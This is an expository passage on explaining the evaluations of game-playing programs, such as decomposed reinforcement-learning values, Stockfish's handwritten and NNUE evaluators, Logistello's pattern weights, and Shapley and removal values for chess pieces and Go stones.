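If the evaluator were linear, the contrastive sum would still work with averages in place of single values. Each contribution would be a feature's weight times the difference between its average after A and its average after B. These averages can describe positions that never occur. For example, if A wins a knight in half of the positions and nothing in the rest, its average advantage is half a knight. AlphaZero and Leela also use neural networks as evaluators, so there are no feature weights to multiply by the averages. These programs can still print the line they explored most, but the evaluation at the end of that line isn't the move's score.

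### Networks built to produce a sum

One way to explain a network that lacks feature weights is to build it so that its output comes from named parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by collecting rewards. The program learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward it will collect after taking action a in situation s. If the rewards come in several types, the program can learn one estimate for each type and add them up. Subtracting one action's estimates from another's, type by type, then gives a list of contributions, as in a linear evaluator. A minimal sufficient explanation can shorten the list.

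The estimates must all describe the same future. In an older method, the program learned each estimate as if it would pursue only that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this method in a small grid game with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. Standing directly below a treasure, the program kept walking into a wall instead of stepping up to take it. The separate estimates showed why. Taking the treasure ended the game, while the estimate for gold was based on the program still being able to get the gold after hitting the wall. A chess commentator would make the same mistake by crediting a move with both a pawn that it wins in one line and a safe king that it gets in another. The researchers' own method updates every estimate on the assumption that the program will next take the action with the highest total.

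They also trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft. Near the landing pad, the program's choices depended almost entirely on speed and distance from the pad, which the total score alone could not have shown. The game's designers had added small rewards for speed and distance to guide learning. The researchers had expected the danger of crashing to matter most.

Many board games offer little to divide. AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game, so splitting the reward by type would leave a single item. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, found a way round this by predicting features instead of rewards. Their model has two stages:

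Q(s, a) = C(G₁(s, a), G₂(s, a), …, Gₙ(s, a))

Each G predicts how much of some feature will accumulate if the program takes action a and then continues with its own preferred actions. In a war game, for example, one G might predict the damage to a base. C, also a neural network, turns the predictions into a score. If the predictions covered only the present, the model would be an ordinary evaluator that combines features of the current situation.

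The predictions are embedded, meaning that the program computes the score from them. This matters for faithfulness because a separate network could predict the damage to a base just as accurately, but the program might not use that prediction when choosing its move.

When C is linear, each prediction's contribution is its weight times the difference between A's and B's values for that prediction. When C isn't linear, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. They follow a straight line from B's predictions to A's, calculate the average slope of C with respect to each prediction along that line, and multiply it by the change in that prediction. These contributions add up to the gap between the two scores, apart from small numerical errors.

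Suppose a score is the number of pieces attacking a king times the number of weak squares around it. Move B leaves 1 attacker and 2 weak squares, for a score of 2. Move A leaves 3 attackers and 4 weak squares, for a score of 12. Along the straight line from B's position to A's, the number of weak squares averages 3, so the two extra attackers contribute 3 × 2 = 6. The number of attackers averages 2, so the two extra weak squares contribute 2 × 2 = 4. These contributions add up to the gap of 10.

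The gap can also be divided in other ways. If we add the attackers first, they contribute 4 and the squares 6. If we add the squares first, the attackers contribute 8 and the squares 2. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the gap, and all three divisions meet that condition. Integrated gradients is a sensible compromise between the two orders, but nothing in the evaluator makes 6 the true contribution of the attackers. Contributions from a nonlinear function also may not be consistent across three moves, as those from a linear function are.

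Lin and colleagues tested the model on the spacecraft game, on balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, players buy buildings that send troops along two lanes, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. A model with 17 predictions, such as the damage each type of unit would do to each base, won almost every game against the opponent it trained with. In the two simpler games, the models did as well as standard networks. Requiring the model to compute its score from named predictions therefore did not visibly reduce performance in these tests, although people had to choose the features for each game.

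Some of the explanations exposed mistakes. When the cart was close to the right edge of its track, the program pushed it left, mainly because of the edge. In the mirror image of that situation, the program should have pushed right, but it pushed left again. The explanation for this second push was the angle of the pole, which showed that the program had not learned that the left edge was dangerous.

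The program lost a game of Tug of War to an unfamiliar opponent because of a similar mistake. It faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had enough money to defend, but it bought only one building there. Its contributions showed that it preferred to save money for a later attack in the top lane. It predicted that spending more would protect the bottom lane, but it gave this advantage too little weight. Lin and colleagues think this was probably because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack. The explanation was useful for finding the fault because it accurately reflected the program's bad judgement.

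In another position, the program predicted that its top base would take 80% damage after one purchase and almost none after another. These predictions explain its choice between the two purchases, but the network that produced them from the board is as hard to interpret as any other. The researchers compared predictions with simulated play and found that the errors were small by the end of training, but they checked only situations that the program reached by itself.

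### Do the reasons help people?

Contrastive explanations are shorter because they leave out what two options share, but the reader has to keep the other option in mind. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with explanations of how a program behaves in general. Some participants were given a complete description of the behaviour, and others were told only how it differed from behaviour they already knew. Complete explanations generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. Comparing two moves on one board may be easier, since the reader can see both, but the study suggests that a list of differences is not always clearer.

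Das and Chernova tested whether the reasons their program took from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation would help beginners play better. The evaluation's factors had different scales, so the researchers first standardized each one using its average and spread over 120 random positions. The result shows how unusual a factor's value is rather than how much it differs between two moves, so a factor could stand out even if its value was the same for both.

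The researchers recruited 68 people online who knew the rules of chess. They excluded eight who missed a day or won every game, leaving 60. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group got no help, and the second saw the best move highlighted. The third also saw a reason from Stockfish's evaluation, and the fourth saw reasons that could also mention captures, checks and checkmate.

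On each of three days, participants played nine endgames against Stockfish. They received help only in the middle three, so the other six measured how well they played alone. Each game could be won in fewer than five moves from the starting position, and players had at most ten. The researchers recorded how often people won and how highly Stockfish ranked their moves among the legal alternatives.

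The group with the fuller reasons did significantly better than the group without help on both measures. It also won more often than the group that saw only the highlighted move, although the quality of its moves was not significantly better. The group whose reasons came from Stockfish's evaluation alone did not significantly outperform the group without help or the group that saw only the highlighted move. The two groups that received reasons did not differ significantly from each other.

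The experiment therefore supports giving beginners reasons that include immediate tactics and checkmate, but it doesn't show that an evaluator's own factors help. With about 15 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The chosen positions also favoured the added knowledge, because a player gains little from hearing about mobility or passed pawns when checkmate is only a few moves away.

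From the second day, people given the fuller reasons were significantly more confident that they had improved than people given reasons from Stockfish's evaluation alone, even though neither measure of play distinguished the two groups.

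## When does a hand-readable evaluator stop being readable?

Samuel's first checkers evaluator had 38 features and could fit on a page. Later programmers kept the weighted sum and added terms. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a description of software from 1988, shows that the chess machine Deep Thought still used this form. Its team chose the weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

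Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor at IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its evaluator recognised roughly 8,000 patterns and gave each a value. It had 54 separate settings and 8,096 table entries, 8,150 numbers in all. A few of these numbers stood for impossible situations, such as a pawn on the first rank, or only controlled other parts of the calculation.

Many of Deep Blue's numbers came from tables like the one for rooks on files. For each file, Deep Blue checked whether an enemy pawn stood on it (2 possibilities), what else blocked or guarded it (4), whether it held a friendly pawn (2), how many rooks could use it (3) and how close it was to the centre (4). That gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, each with its own value, and White and Black had separate tables. Samuel might have counted all of this as one feature. The growth from 38 to 8,000 therefore overstates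 how much more there was to understand, because many of the new numbers were values for combinations of a few familiar properties.

Deep Blue's team couldn't manage 8,000 evaluation values one at a time, so they wrote a separate program that set related values together and adjusted them to the position on the board before each search. During the search, the machine also scaled some values, including those for king safety, according to the pieces that remained. A list of weights printed for one search would therefore have been partly out of date by the next.

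### A short sum of unfamiliar terms

Programs for Othello went much further. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, describes how his program Logistello grew from a handful of features with hand-set weights to about 100,000 features with over 1.2 million fitted weights. Its evaluator has the form

e(p) = g(w₁c₁(p) + w₂c₂(p) + … + wₙcₙ(p))

Each c is 1 if a particular arrangement of discs is on the board and 0 if it isn't. The function g only rescales the total, so it never changes which of two positions scores higher.

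The arrangements come from 11 shapes, such as a diagonal, a row or a 3 × 3 corner. Each square is black, white or empty, so a row of eight squares has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements, and a 3 × 3 corner has 19,683. If we count mirror images once, the 11 shapes allow about 114,000 arrangements. Logistello had separate weights for 13 stages of the game, which would make nearly 1.5 million weights. Buro's lower figure is consistent with this, since he left out arrangements that were too rare in the training positions.

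The extra weights made Logistello stronger. Buro estimates that the last change in method, from an earlier statistical fit to one large regression, improved play as much as searching two plies deeper. In August 1997 the program beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to none.

The evaluator has over a million weights, but only 47 apply to any one position: one for each of the 46 places on the board where a shape fits, and one for whether the number of empty squares is odd or even. Comparing moves can involve fewer weights. If Black opens the game on d3, only d3 and d4 change, and they belong to seven of the 46 places. A program could print the changes at those seven places, which would add up exactly to the change in the patterns' total.

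The individual items are hard to interpret. One of the seven would be the change in value between two complete arrangements of the d-file, and players have no name for either. The shapes also overlap. Each corner square belongs to six of the 46 places, so the value of holding a corner is spread over six numbers, and the fitting method may have divided it among them arbitrarily. Although Logistello's sum for a single position is short enough to print, its terms mean very little to an Othello player. Deep Blue's evaluator was too long to survey, but a chess player could understand most of its entries one by one.

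### How many coefficients can people use?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how people cope with linear models of different lengths. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

In the first experiment, some people saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and half saw only the model's predictions. Another group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features of each, and the models' rounded predictions were nearly always the same, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

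After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers made this last comparison only after seeing the data, but the result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

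Being able to predict the model's output did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people shown a two-feature model with its coefficients followed it no more closely than people shown an eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. Both groups would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions.

The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment gave the same result. In the third, where people priced every apartment before they saw the model, the difference disappeared.

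The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment, so they ran a fourth experiment using only the two-feature model. As before, showing people the coefficients, even just two of them, made them worse at correcting the mistake. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, showing the coefficients made no significant difference.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a strong chess player may be much better at noticing an odd position. The experiments also don't show how many terms make an evaluator unreadable. But they do separate two uses of a readable model that are easy to confuse, finding its errors and deciding whether to trust one of its outputs. The researchers designed the trap apartments by looking at the coefficient for bathrooms and working out where it would fail, and they note that this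 would have been harder with a hidden model. A programmer debugging an evaluator is in the researchers' position, while a player deciding whether to trust one score is closer to the participants.

The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, because it was correlated with the number of bedrooms. The researchers thought people might have taken the negative weight for a mistake. Someone reading a chess evaluator would face the same puzzle if it gave a bonus for doubled pawns.

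### What Stockfish gave up

Users of Stockfish's handwritten evaluator could ask for a short table instead of reading every factor. The table gave subtotals for ideas such as king safety, mobility, threats, space and pawn structure, along with a score for how well the pieces were placed. A player could see, for example, that White's advantage came mostly from mobility. But a subtotal near zero could hide a strength and a weakness that cancelled out, as with the broad concepts in QBKG's tree.

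The network that replaced this evaluator, NNUE, starts from the placement of the pieces. It was first used in shogi, or Japanese chess, and its first layer is fairly easy to understand. In the discussion *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation* (smatovic, syzygy and Blass, 2024), H. G. Muller explained that most of the network's numbers are entries in piece-square tables. A piece-square table is an old device that gives each kind of piece a value on each square, such as a bonus for a knight in the centre.

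A popular form of NNUE has 256 sets of these tables for every square on which the king might stand. With 10 kinds of piece (five for each side, leaving out the kings), 64 squares for the piece and 64 for the king, that makes 256 × 10 × 64 × 64, or about 10.5 million numbers. To score a position, the program looks up 256 numbers for each piece and adds them, which gives 256 totals:

aⱼ = bⱼ + Σ wⱼ(king's square, piece, piece's square)

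Here j runs from 1 to 256, the sum is over all the pieces except the kings, and b is a constant. The program computes these totals once from each player's side, using that player's king. It then clips them, raising negative totals to 0 and lowering very large ones to a maximum. A few small layers combine the clipped totals into one score.

This design explains the "efficiently updatable" in the name. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the 256 numbers for its old square and adds the 256 for its new one. Only a king move forces it to look up everything again for that side.

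Before clipping, the network is 256 linear evaluators side by side, and anyone could read off what a knight on f5 adds to the 37th total. Clipping makes that number hard to use. Suppose the knight adds 15. If the total would otherwise be 40, it rises to 55 and the next layer receives 15 more. If the total would otherwise be −30, it rises to −15, the program clips both values to 0, and the knight makes no difference through that total. The knight's effect therefore varies between positions, even though its weight is the same whenever the king is on that square. A change in the 37th total is also hard to interpret, because nobody has said what that total measures.

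Andreas Matthies, another programmer in the thread, had modified Stockfish to print every stage of this calculation. For the starting position, it printed the 1,024 values that enter the small layers, then layers of 16 and 32 values, and then a single final number. He acknowledged that the printout was not enough to understand the evaluation in detail.

The network made Stockfish much stronger from the start. In August 2020 the Stockfish project reported a match of 60,000 fast games in which the version with the network beat the version without it 24,193 times and lost 8,543 times. That is a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. The developers later put the difference at about 250 points, which means the stronger side should score about 81%.

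Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluator in the program, unchanged, for three years. According to *Remove classical evaluation*, the note on the 2023 code change that deleted it, they had thought it might suggest further inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but this never happened. By then Stockfish used it only for positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where its speed mattered more than its errors. In three tests of 100,000 games each, deleting it weakened Stockfish by about 2 Elo. The loss was much smaller than the 250-point gap because the network was already scoring almost every position that mattered.

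Stockfish's hand-written evaluator took up about a quarter of the program, and the developers saw little reason to keep maintaining it, though they still called it "probably the best of its class". They also hoped that removing it would encourage someone to build a faster, rougher network for lopsided positions, and Stockfish 16.1 does contain a small network beside the large one. In their note on the removal, the developers gave reasons of strength and upkeep and didn't mention players who used the evaluator to understand a position.

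### Was the old evaluator ever understandable?

Some of those players objected. Uri Blass wrote in the forum thread that he preferred programs whose workings people could understand. He could partly follow a handwritten evaluator by reading its code, but when he opened a network file he saw only meaningless characters. Muller replied that the test was unfair, because a handwritten evaluator would look much the same once compiled into machine code.

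A programmer who posts as syzygy argued that "hand-crafted" describes how people built an evaluator and doesn't imply that anyone understands it. He said a simple network repeats one type of calculation, while a complex handwritten evaluator contains dozens or hundreds of different ones. The handwritten evaluator's weights, he said, come from hundreds of thousands of hours of computer testing, not human intuition. He also asked whether anyone understood how Magnus Carlsen evaluates a position, since he believed Carlsen himself does not. Blass answered that he had never expected to understand how people evaluate.

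Syzygy is right about the evaluator's weights, and Blass is right about its features. Knowing that the program subtracts 15 centipawns for an isolated pawn doesn't tell a reader why 15 works better than 10. Whoever set the weight by hand may not know either. Deep Blue's team set most of its weights by hand, and an automated check later showed that those for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low. By contrast, the code for an isolated pawn defines something a player can find on the board, so a reader can check whether the definition is sensible, whereas the 37th total in a network has no such definition.

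Erhard Henkes wanted the old evaluator back because he used Stockfish as a coach, and a human player could work with its subtotals for king safety or mobility. The newer version prints a value for each piece, and he complained that nobody could explain those values. Another poster suggested that he judge such things himself, since people and networks both did it better than the old code. Blass replied that this was true only of top players. Neither offered evidence about learning, and Das and Chernova's small experiment did not detect a benefit from Stockfish's own factors.

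Anyone can still install an old version of Stockfish, and its evaluation table faithfully explains the old evaluator's score. If a player uses the table to explain a move that the new network chose, it provides only a rationale, which may be misleading where the two evaluators disagree.

Researchers still use the old terms, but as ready-made definitions of chess ideas, as in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) used ten of them, including mobility, threats, space and passed pawns, to study a program that occasionally chooses a move for a player. Their program picks the move that gives that particular player the best chance of winning, allowing for the player's likely mistakes.

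The researchers classed each term's value as low, medium or high in every position, then compared the positions where the program intervened with those where it didn't. For simulated players rated 800, positions with an especially weak enemy king were about 19 percentage points more common when the program intervened than when it didn't. At a rating of 2400, king safety was not among the ten largest differences. The researchers suggest that weak players, unlike strong ones, need help to finish an attack. They also warn that the program doesn't use these terms, so the comparison describes when it intervenes but doesn't explain how it decides.

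### Evaluators built to stay readable

In *Logic-based AI for Interpretable Board Game Winner Prediction with Tsetlin Machine*, Giri, Granmo and colleagues (2022) tried to build a new evaluator for Hex from parts that a person can read. In Hex, Black tries to connect the top and bottom of the board, and White the left and right. A Tsetlin machine learns rules called clauses. Each clause is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as a black piece on d2, a black piece on c4 and no white piece on some other cell. Clauses that match a position vote for a winner, and the machine predicts the side with more votes.

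Giri and colleagues trained 10,000 clauses on positions from games a strong Hex program played against itself on a small 6 × 6 board. On positions held back from training, the clauses predicted the winner 92.1% of the time, compared with 90.7% for a five-layer neural network and 87.1% for a single decision tree. Always guessing Black would have been right for about 61% of the whole collection. They argue that their result contradicts the idea that a readable model must be less accurate. It does for this board and this network, but the strongest Hex programs use neural networks on much larger boards, and a model that predicts winners accurately may not play well.

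A set of 10,000 clauses may not be readable, though. The votes form a sum like Logistello's, and a single clause rarely settles a prediction. One clause that the researchers print requires two black pieces that form a bridge, a pair that the opponent cannot separate, but it also requires 11 other things to be absent. To explain one prediction, the researchers combine all the matching clauses and count how often these require a piece on each cell. In their example, the highest counts fall on a cell that secures White's winning chain. The resulting map of counts is easy to read because it omits much of what the clauses computed, including the conditions about absent pieces and which pieces had to occur together.

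A decision tree applies a series of tests and branches on each result, so a person can trace a decision from start to finish. In *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (2025), Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues used one to explain the moves of a program that chooses by search. They used random variation and selection to evolve short programs. Each short program checks something on the board, such as whether a cell is empty, and a decision tree then learns to predict the move from the results.

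For Tic-Tac-Toe, 21 such programs were enough. One path through the tree checks whether the player holds the first two cells of a column and the third is free, then plays there, which is how most people would explain the move. For Connect 4, the tree needed 379 programs for 439 moves, nearly one per move. The researchers found the result incomprehensible, which they attribute to programs that looked at only one or two cells. They suggest adding higher-level operations such as counting pieces. They don't report how often either tree predicts the right move in new positions, so the Connect 4 tree may have done little more than memorise its examples.

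In chess, readable rules have had only modest success. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2026) learn tactics as logical rules that suggest moves. In what they call preliminary work, the best set of tactics suggested moves about as strong as a human beginner's.

AI coding agents can now write whole chess programs, so they are another way to get an evaluator in ordinary code. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (2026) examines engines that agents wrote in languages from C to Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. The study searches each engine's code and documentation for signs of 38 features. Nearly all the engines share the basics, such as the rules of the game. They differ in their evaluation and in refinements to their search, and the study links these differences to the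 gap between engines rated about 1500 and those rated about 2000. Because evaluation and search vary together, we can't tell from the ratings how much strength came from the evaluators alone.

Searching code this way works because programmers, and the agents trained on their work, use conventional names. A network file has no such names to search for. But a matching name shows only that the code mentions the feature. Somebody still has to read the code to find out what it measures and how much it adds to the score.

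## Which pieces does a neural evaluator's score depend on?

The simplest way to attribute a network's score to the pieces is to take one piece off the board and see how the score changes. If E(P) is the evaluation of position P, the removal value of piece x is

E(P) − E(P without x)

When a higher score is better for White, a white piece that helps White has a positive removal value, and a black piece that helps Black has a negative one.

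Stockfish's "eval" command prints these values for every piece except the kings. It removes each of these pieces in turn, evaluates the board and puts the piece back. Sobczyk (2021) added this feature in *Change trace with NNUE eval support*, and it is still in the 2026 source code. The command uses the large network's output without any search, so the values depend only on the evaluator.

In Sobczyk's example it is Black's turn. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, and Black has six pawns to White's five. The handwritten evaluator, which Stockfish still contained in 2021, put Black ahead by 1.00. The network put White ahead by 1.54. These are some of the network's removal values:

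| Piece | Removal value (pawns) |
|---|---|
| White queen on d8 | +12.4 |
| Black queen on g6 | −5.04 |
| White rook on g2 | +6.03 |
| Black rook on b7 | −3.89 |
| Black bishop on e8 | −1.62 |
| Black pawn on e5 | +0.12 |
| Black pawn on h4 | +1.17 |

White's queen, deep in Black's position, has more than twice the value of Black's queen. The two black pawns have positive values, which means the network scores White higher when they are on the board. The pawn on e5 blocks the diagonal of Black's bishop, which may be why it is worth so little to Black.

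The 23 removal values add up to about +16.2, while the score to be explained is +1.54. Each value is measured with every other piece still on the board. If two pieces give checkmate together, removing either one loses the mate, so both get full credit for it. If either piece could have given mate without the other, removing just one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit.

The same command also splits the network's score into two parts, labelled "material" and "positional", and these do add up to the total. In the example, the material part favours Black by 0.57 and the positional part favours White by 2.12. This split helps explain the disagreement with the handwritten evaluator, but it doesn't show which pieces are responsible.

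### Sharing the credit

Suppose White has a rook and a bishop against a bare king, and an evaluator gives White's chances as follows, with a draw counted as half a win. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| White's pieces besides the king | White's chances |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Rook | 0.70 |
| Bishop | 0.60 |
| Rook and bishop | 0.95 |

The rook's removal value is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and the bishop's is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Together they come to 0.60, but the two pieces raise White's chances by only 0.45. The difference of 0.15 is what the pieces gain by working together:

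0.95 − 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.15

Each removal value includes this gain in full, so the sum counts it twice.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids the double counting. A piece's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the pieces could be added to the board. The rook adds 0.20 if added first and 0.35 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.275. The bishop adds 0.10 or 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0.175. The two values add up to 0.45.

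For n pieces, the Shapley value of piece x is

φ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ E(S with x) − E(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other pieces, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the pieces in which exactly the pieces in S come before x.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in the 1950s that only this division meets four conditions. The values add up to the total. Two pieces that always add the same amount get the same value, and a piece that never adds anything gets zero. If one evaluator is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs. These conditions are a good argument for the formula as a fair way of sharing credit, but the effects inside a network don't have to be split equally between two pieces.

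### Shapley values on real boards

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applied this to chess engines using SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. Centipawn scores have no upper limit, and engines represent a forced mate by an arbitrary huge number, so Spinnato uses the Lichess formula to convert each score to a number p between 0 and 1. This number works better as an expected score than as the probability that White wins, which is what Spinnato calls it, because two bare kings get 0.5 although neither side can win.

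The kings always stay on the board, and so do the side to move and the castling rights. The Shapley values then divide the difference between the position's score and 0.5. The smallest example has two white rooks, on e4 and e3, against a black queen on c6, and Stockfish considers it a draw. With so few pieces, Spinnato can show all eight boards:

| Pieces besides the kings | p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
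| Rook on e4 | 0.983 |
| Rook on e3 | 0.980 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 |
| Queen | 0.017 |
| Queen and rook on e4 | 0.277 |
| Queen and rook on e3 | 0.283 |
| Queen and both rooks | 0.500 |

The formula gives +0.28 for each rook and −0.56 for the queen, which sum to zero. Each rook's Shapley value is higher than its removal value of about 0.22, mainly because of a board with no queen. Adding a rook to two bare kings turns a draw into a nearly certain win and adds 0.48. That case has a weight of one third, so it contributes 0.16 of the rook's 0.28, more than half. Spinnato warns that a Shapley value is an average over many boards and does not measure what would happen if the piece disappeared from this one.

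The larger examples use Stockfish 17.1, which gets five seconds for the real position and a tenth of a second for each altered one. The program tries at most 10,000 altered boards. In one endgame, Black's rook on b5 is hemmed in by pawns and contributes 0.32 to Black's side, while White's free rook on b2 contributes 0.56 to White's. Spinnato attributes the difference to mobility. In another endgame, a bishop with open lines outscores a knight by 0.36 to 0.26. In a third, where pawns block the bishop, the knight outscores it by 0.40 to 0.27.

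These results agree with what a chess teacher would expect, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because in all three positions the piece with the higher value belongs to the winning side. The values have to add up to that side's advantage, so its pieces will tend to have higher values whether or not they are better placed. In the position with the trapped rook, for example, White's score is 0.975, so White's pieces must outweigh Black's by 0.475 in total. A better test would move the trapped rook to an open file, check that the overall score stayed similar and see whether the rook's value rose.

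In another position, the black queen is the worst piece on the board and a white bishop is the second best, because the bishop pins the queen. The queen can't leave the bishop's line without exposing the black king. Spinnato suggests that such values could help a beginner notice the pin. They would be a hint at most, because the same two values could also come from a position in which the bishop was about to capture the queen.

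A piece can also lower its owner's chances. In one position that Black is winning, White's pawn on f4 lowers White's chances by 0.16. On several of the altered boards, White could give checkmate if the pawn were out of the way. White has no such mate in the actual position, so the pawn's value partly reflects chances that would exist only if other pieces were missing too.

Spinnato also compared Stockfish and Leela on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both engines scored White as better, but Stockfish gave White's rook on f6 a much higher value than Black's queen on h8, while Leela gave the two similar values. Engines can therefore agree on which side is better and still depend on different pieces, although one position isn't enough to establish how common this is.

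The number of possible boards doubles with each piece other than the kings, so n pieces give 2ⁿ boards, and the 30 at the start of a game would give more than a billion. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces, which takes about five minutes on a laptop chip, so the method suits endgames. It also can't give the kings a value, and in one of the examples the best move is a quiet king move to g1. Spinnato hopes the values will help people learn chess but has not tested them with learners.

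All these values explain the score of one position. To explain a preference for move A over move B, one could calculate the values for the position after each move, then subtract piece by piece. The differences would add up to the gap between the two scores, because both sets of values use the same baseline of 0.5.

### What this means for fixed piece values

Average piece values, such as 3 for a knight, don't account for the particular position. To measure how much the position matters, Tang and colleagues calculated removal values for 533,540 positions from 7,656 slow games that grandmasters played in 2023. They had Stockfish 17 search each position to a depth of 20, with and without each piece, which produced 12,263,049 values.

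They then trained small networks to predict a piece's removal value. The first kind received only the piece's type, colour and square, and had an average error of 78 centipawns. Adding a layer or more information about the square changed the error by less than one centipawn. The second kind also received a summary of the whole board, consisting of 512 numbers from a network trained to compress and rebuild positions. Its average error on games it had not trained on was 65 centipawns, 16% lower.

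Even a table with a separate value for every piece on every square misses how a piece's value depends on the other pieces. Tang and colleagues give the example of a black bishop on g7 in two different games. The first network values it at 539 centipawns in both. The second values it at 453 in the game where White's pawns block its diagonal and 950 in the game where it supports an attack.

The 13-centipawn improvement is a minimum for how much the rest of the board matters. Some of the remaining 65 centipawns is probably also context the second network failed to learn, since its summary didn't include whose turn it was. But some could be noise in the values, because Stockfish can return different scores for the same position when it runs on several processor cores.

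Tang and colleagues also divided the median value for each type of piece by the pawn's, which gave 1 for a pawn, 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and 5.14 for a queen. The knight and bishop values look normal, but a player who used these numbers to judge exchanges would give up a queen for a bishop and a knight, which total 6.83.

They think the rook and queen get low values because Stockfish's scale follows the chances of winning. Once a player has lost a knight's worth of material, losing more changes the likely result less and less. This seems plausible and fits how removal values behave in general. Each value measures the effect of removing one piece from an otherwise complete board, so adding them together to judge a trade makes no sense.

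### Groups of stones in Go

In Go, players place black and white stones on a grid to surround territory, and a stone's importance depends heavily on its neighbours. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, therefore tried to find the groups of stones that matter to KataGo, a free program that has beaten top professionals. They worked with the network's value output, which they converted to the log-odds of a white win:

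v = log(p / (1 − p))

The effect of a group S is what it adds beyond the effects of all the smaller groups within it:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The sum runs over every group T inside S, including the empty group and S itself. For two stones, this is the same calculation that gave 0.15 for the rook and bishop. Adding the effects of all groups gives the exact score. Dividing each effect equally among the group's members gives the Shapley values, so the rook's 0.275 is its own 0.20 plus half of 0.15.

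An effect of this kind appears only when every stone in the group is present. Zhou and colleagues added a second kind, which appears when at least one of the stones is present. For example, any one of three stones might be enough to save a threatened group. They divided the score between the two kinds so that the total size of the effects was as small as possible.

The study varied five white and five black stones on each board and left the others in place. Keeping or removing each of the ten gives 1,024 boards. Between 80% and 85% of the possible effects were negligible, and in a refined version more than 90% were small. A limited number of effects could reproduce the network's scores on the 1,024 boards fairly closely.

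Any function of ten stones can be written exactly as a sum of such effects, so a good match doesn't by itself show that KataGo recognises these shapes. The finding is that so few of the effects are large. This result depends partly on the method, because the researchers allowed each score to shift by up to 0.38 in log-odds to remove what they regarded as noise. A shift of that size raises a 50% chance to 59%.

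A single board still needed about 100 to 250 effects, too many to teach. The researchers worked with professional players to mark 50 combinations of stones, then calculated a value for each one from all the effects that included it. Some results made sense to the players. In one game, adding a white stone to a group lowered White's advantage, and the players agreed the stone was a wasted move. Other results confused them, such as when one group of three stones was worth +1.00 to White but another that shared two of those stones was worth −1.15.

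Zhou and colleagues suggest that the confusing cases may contain new insights into Go, but these cases could also be side effects of the method. To find out, someone would have to check whether these shapes help predict the results of real games. The players who judged the method's results also co-wrote the paper, so their agreement is not independent support.

The work also shows a problem with all attributions of this kind, since the results depend on what counts as one unit. Suppose three stones add 0.6 to the score, but only when all three are present. Each stone has a Shapley value of 0.2, so two of them together have 0.4. If we treat those two as a single unit, the 0.6 is split between two units and the pair gets only 0.3. In chess, the three pawns in front of a castled king could likewise have one value as a group and a different total as separate pawns.

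### Boards that could never arise

Removing a piece can create an illegal position. In the Stockfish example at the start of this section, the black pawn on h4 stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1. Without the pawn, White's king is in check on Black's turn, which can never happen in a legal game. The command passes the board to the network without testing for this, so the pawn's surprising value of +1.17 partly reflects the network's evaluation of an illegal position.

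Removing the bishop on e8 causes a milder version of the problem, because White's queen then gives check to Black's king. The resulting position is legal, but Stockfish's "eval" command prints no overall evaluation when the player to move is in check. It still evaluates the boards it creates by removing pieces, even when that player is in check.

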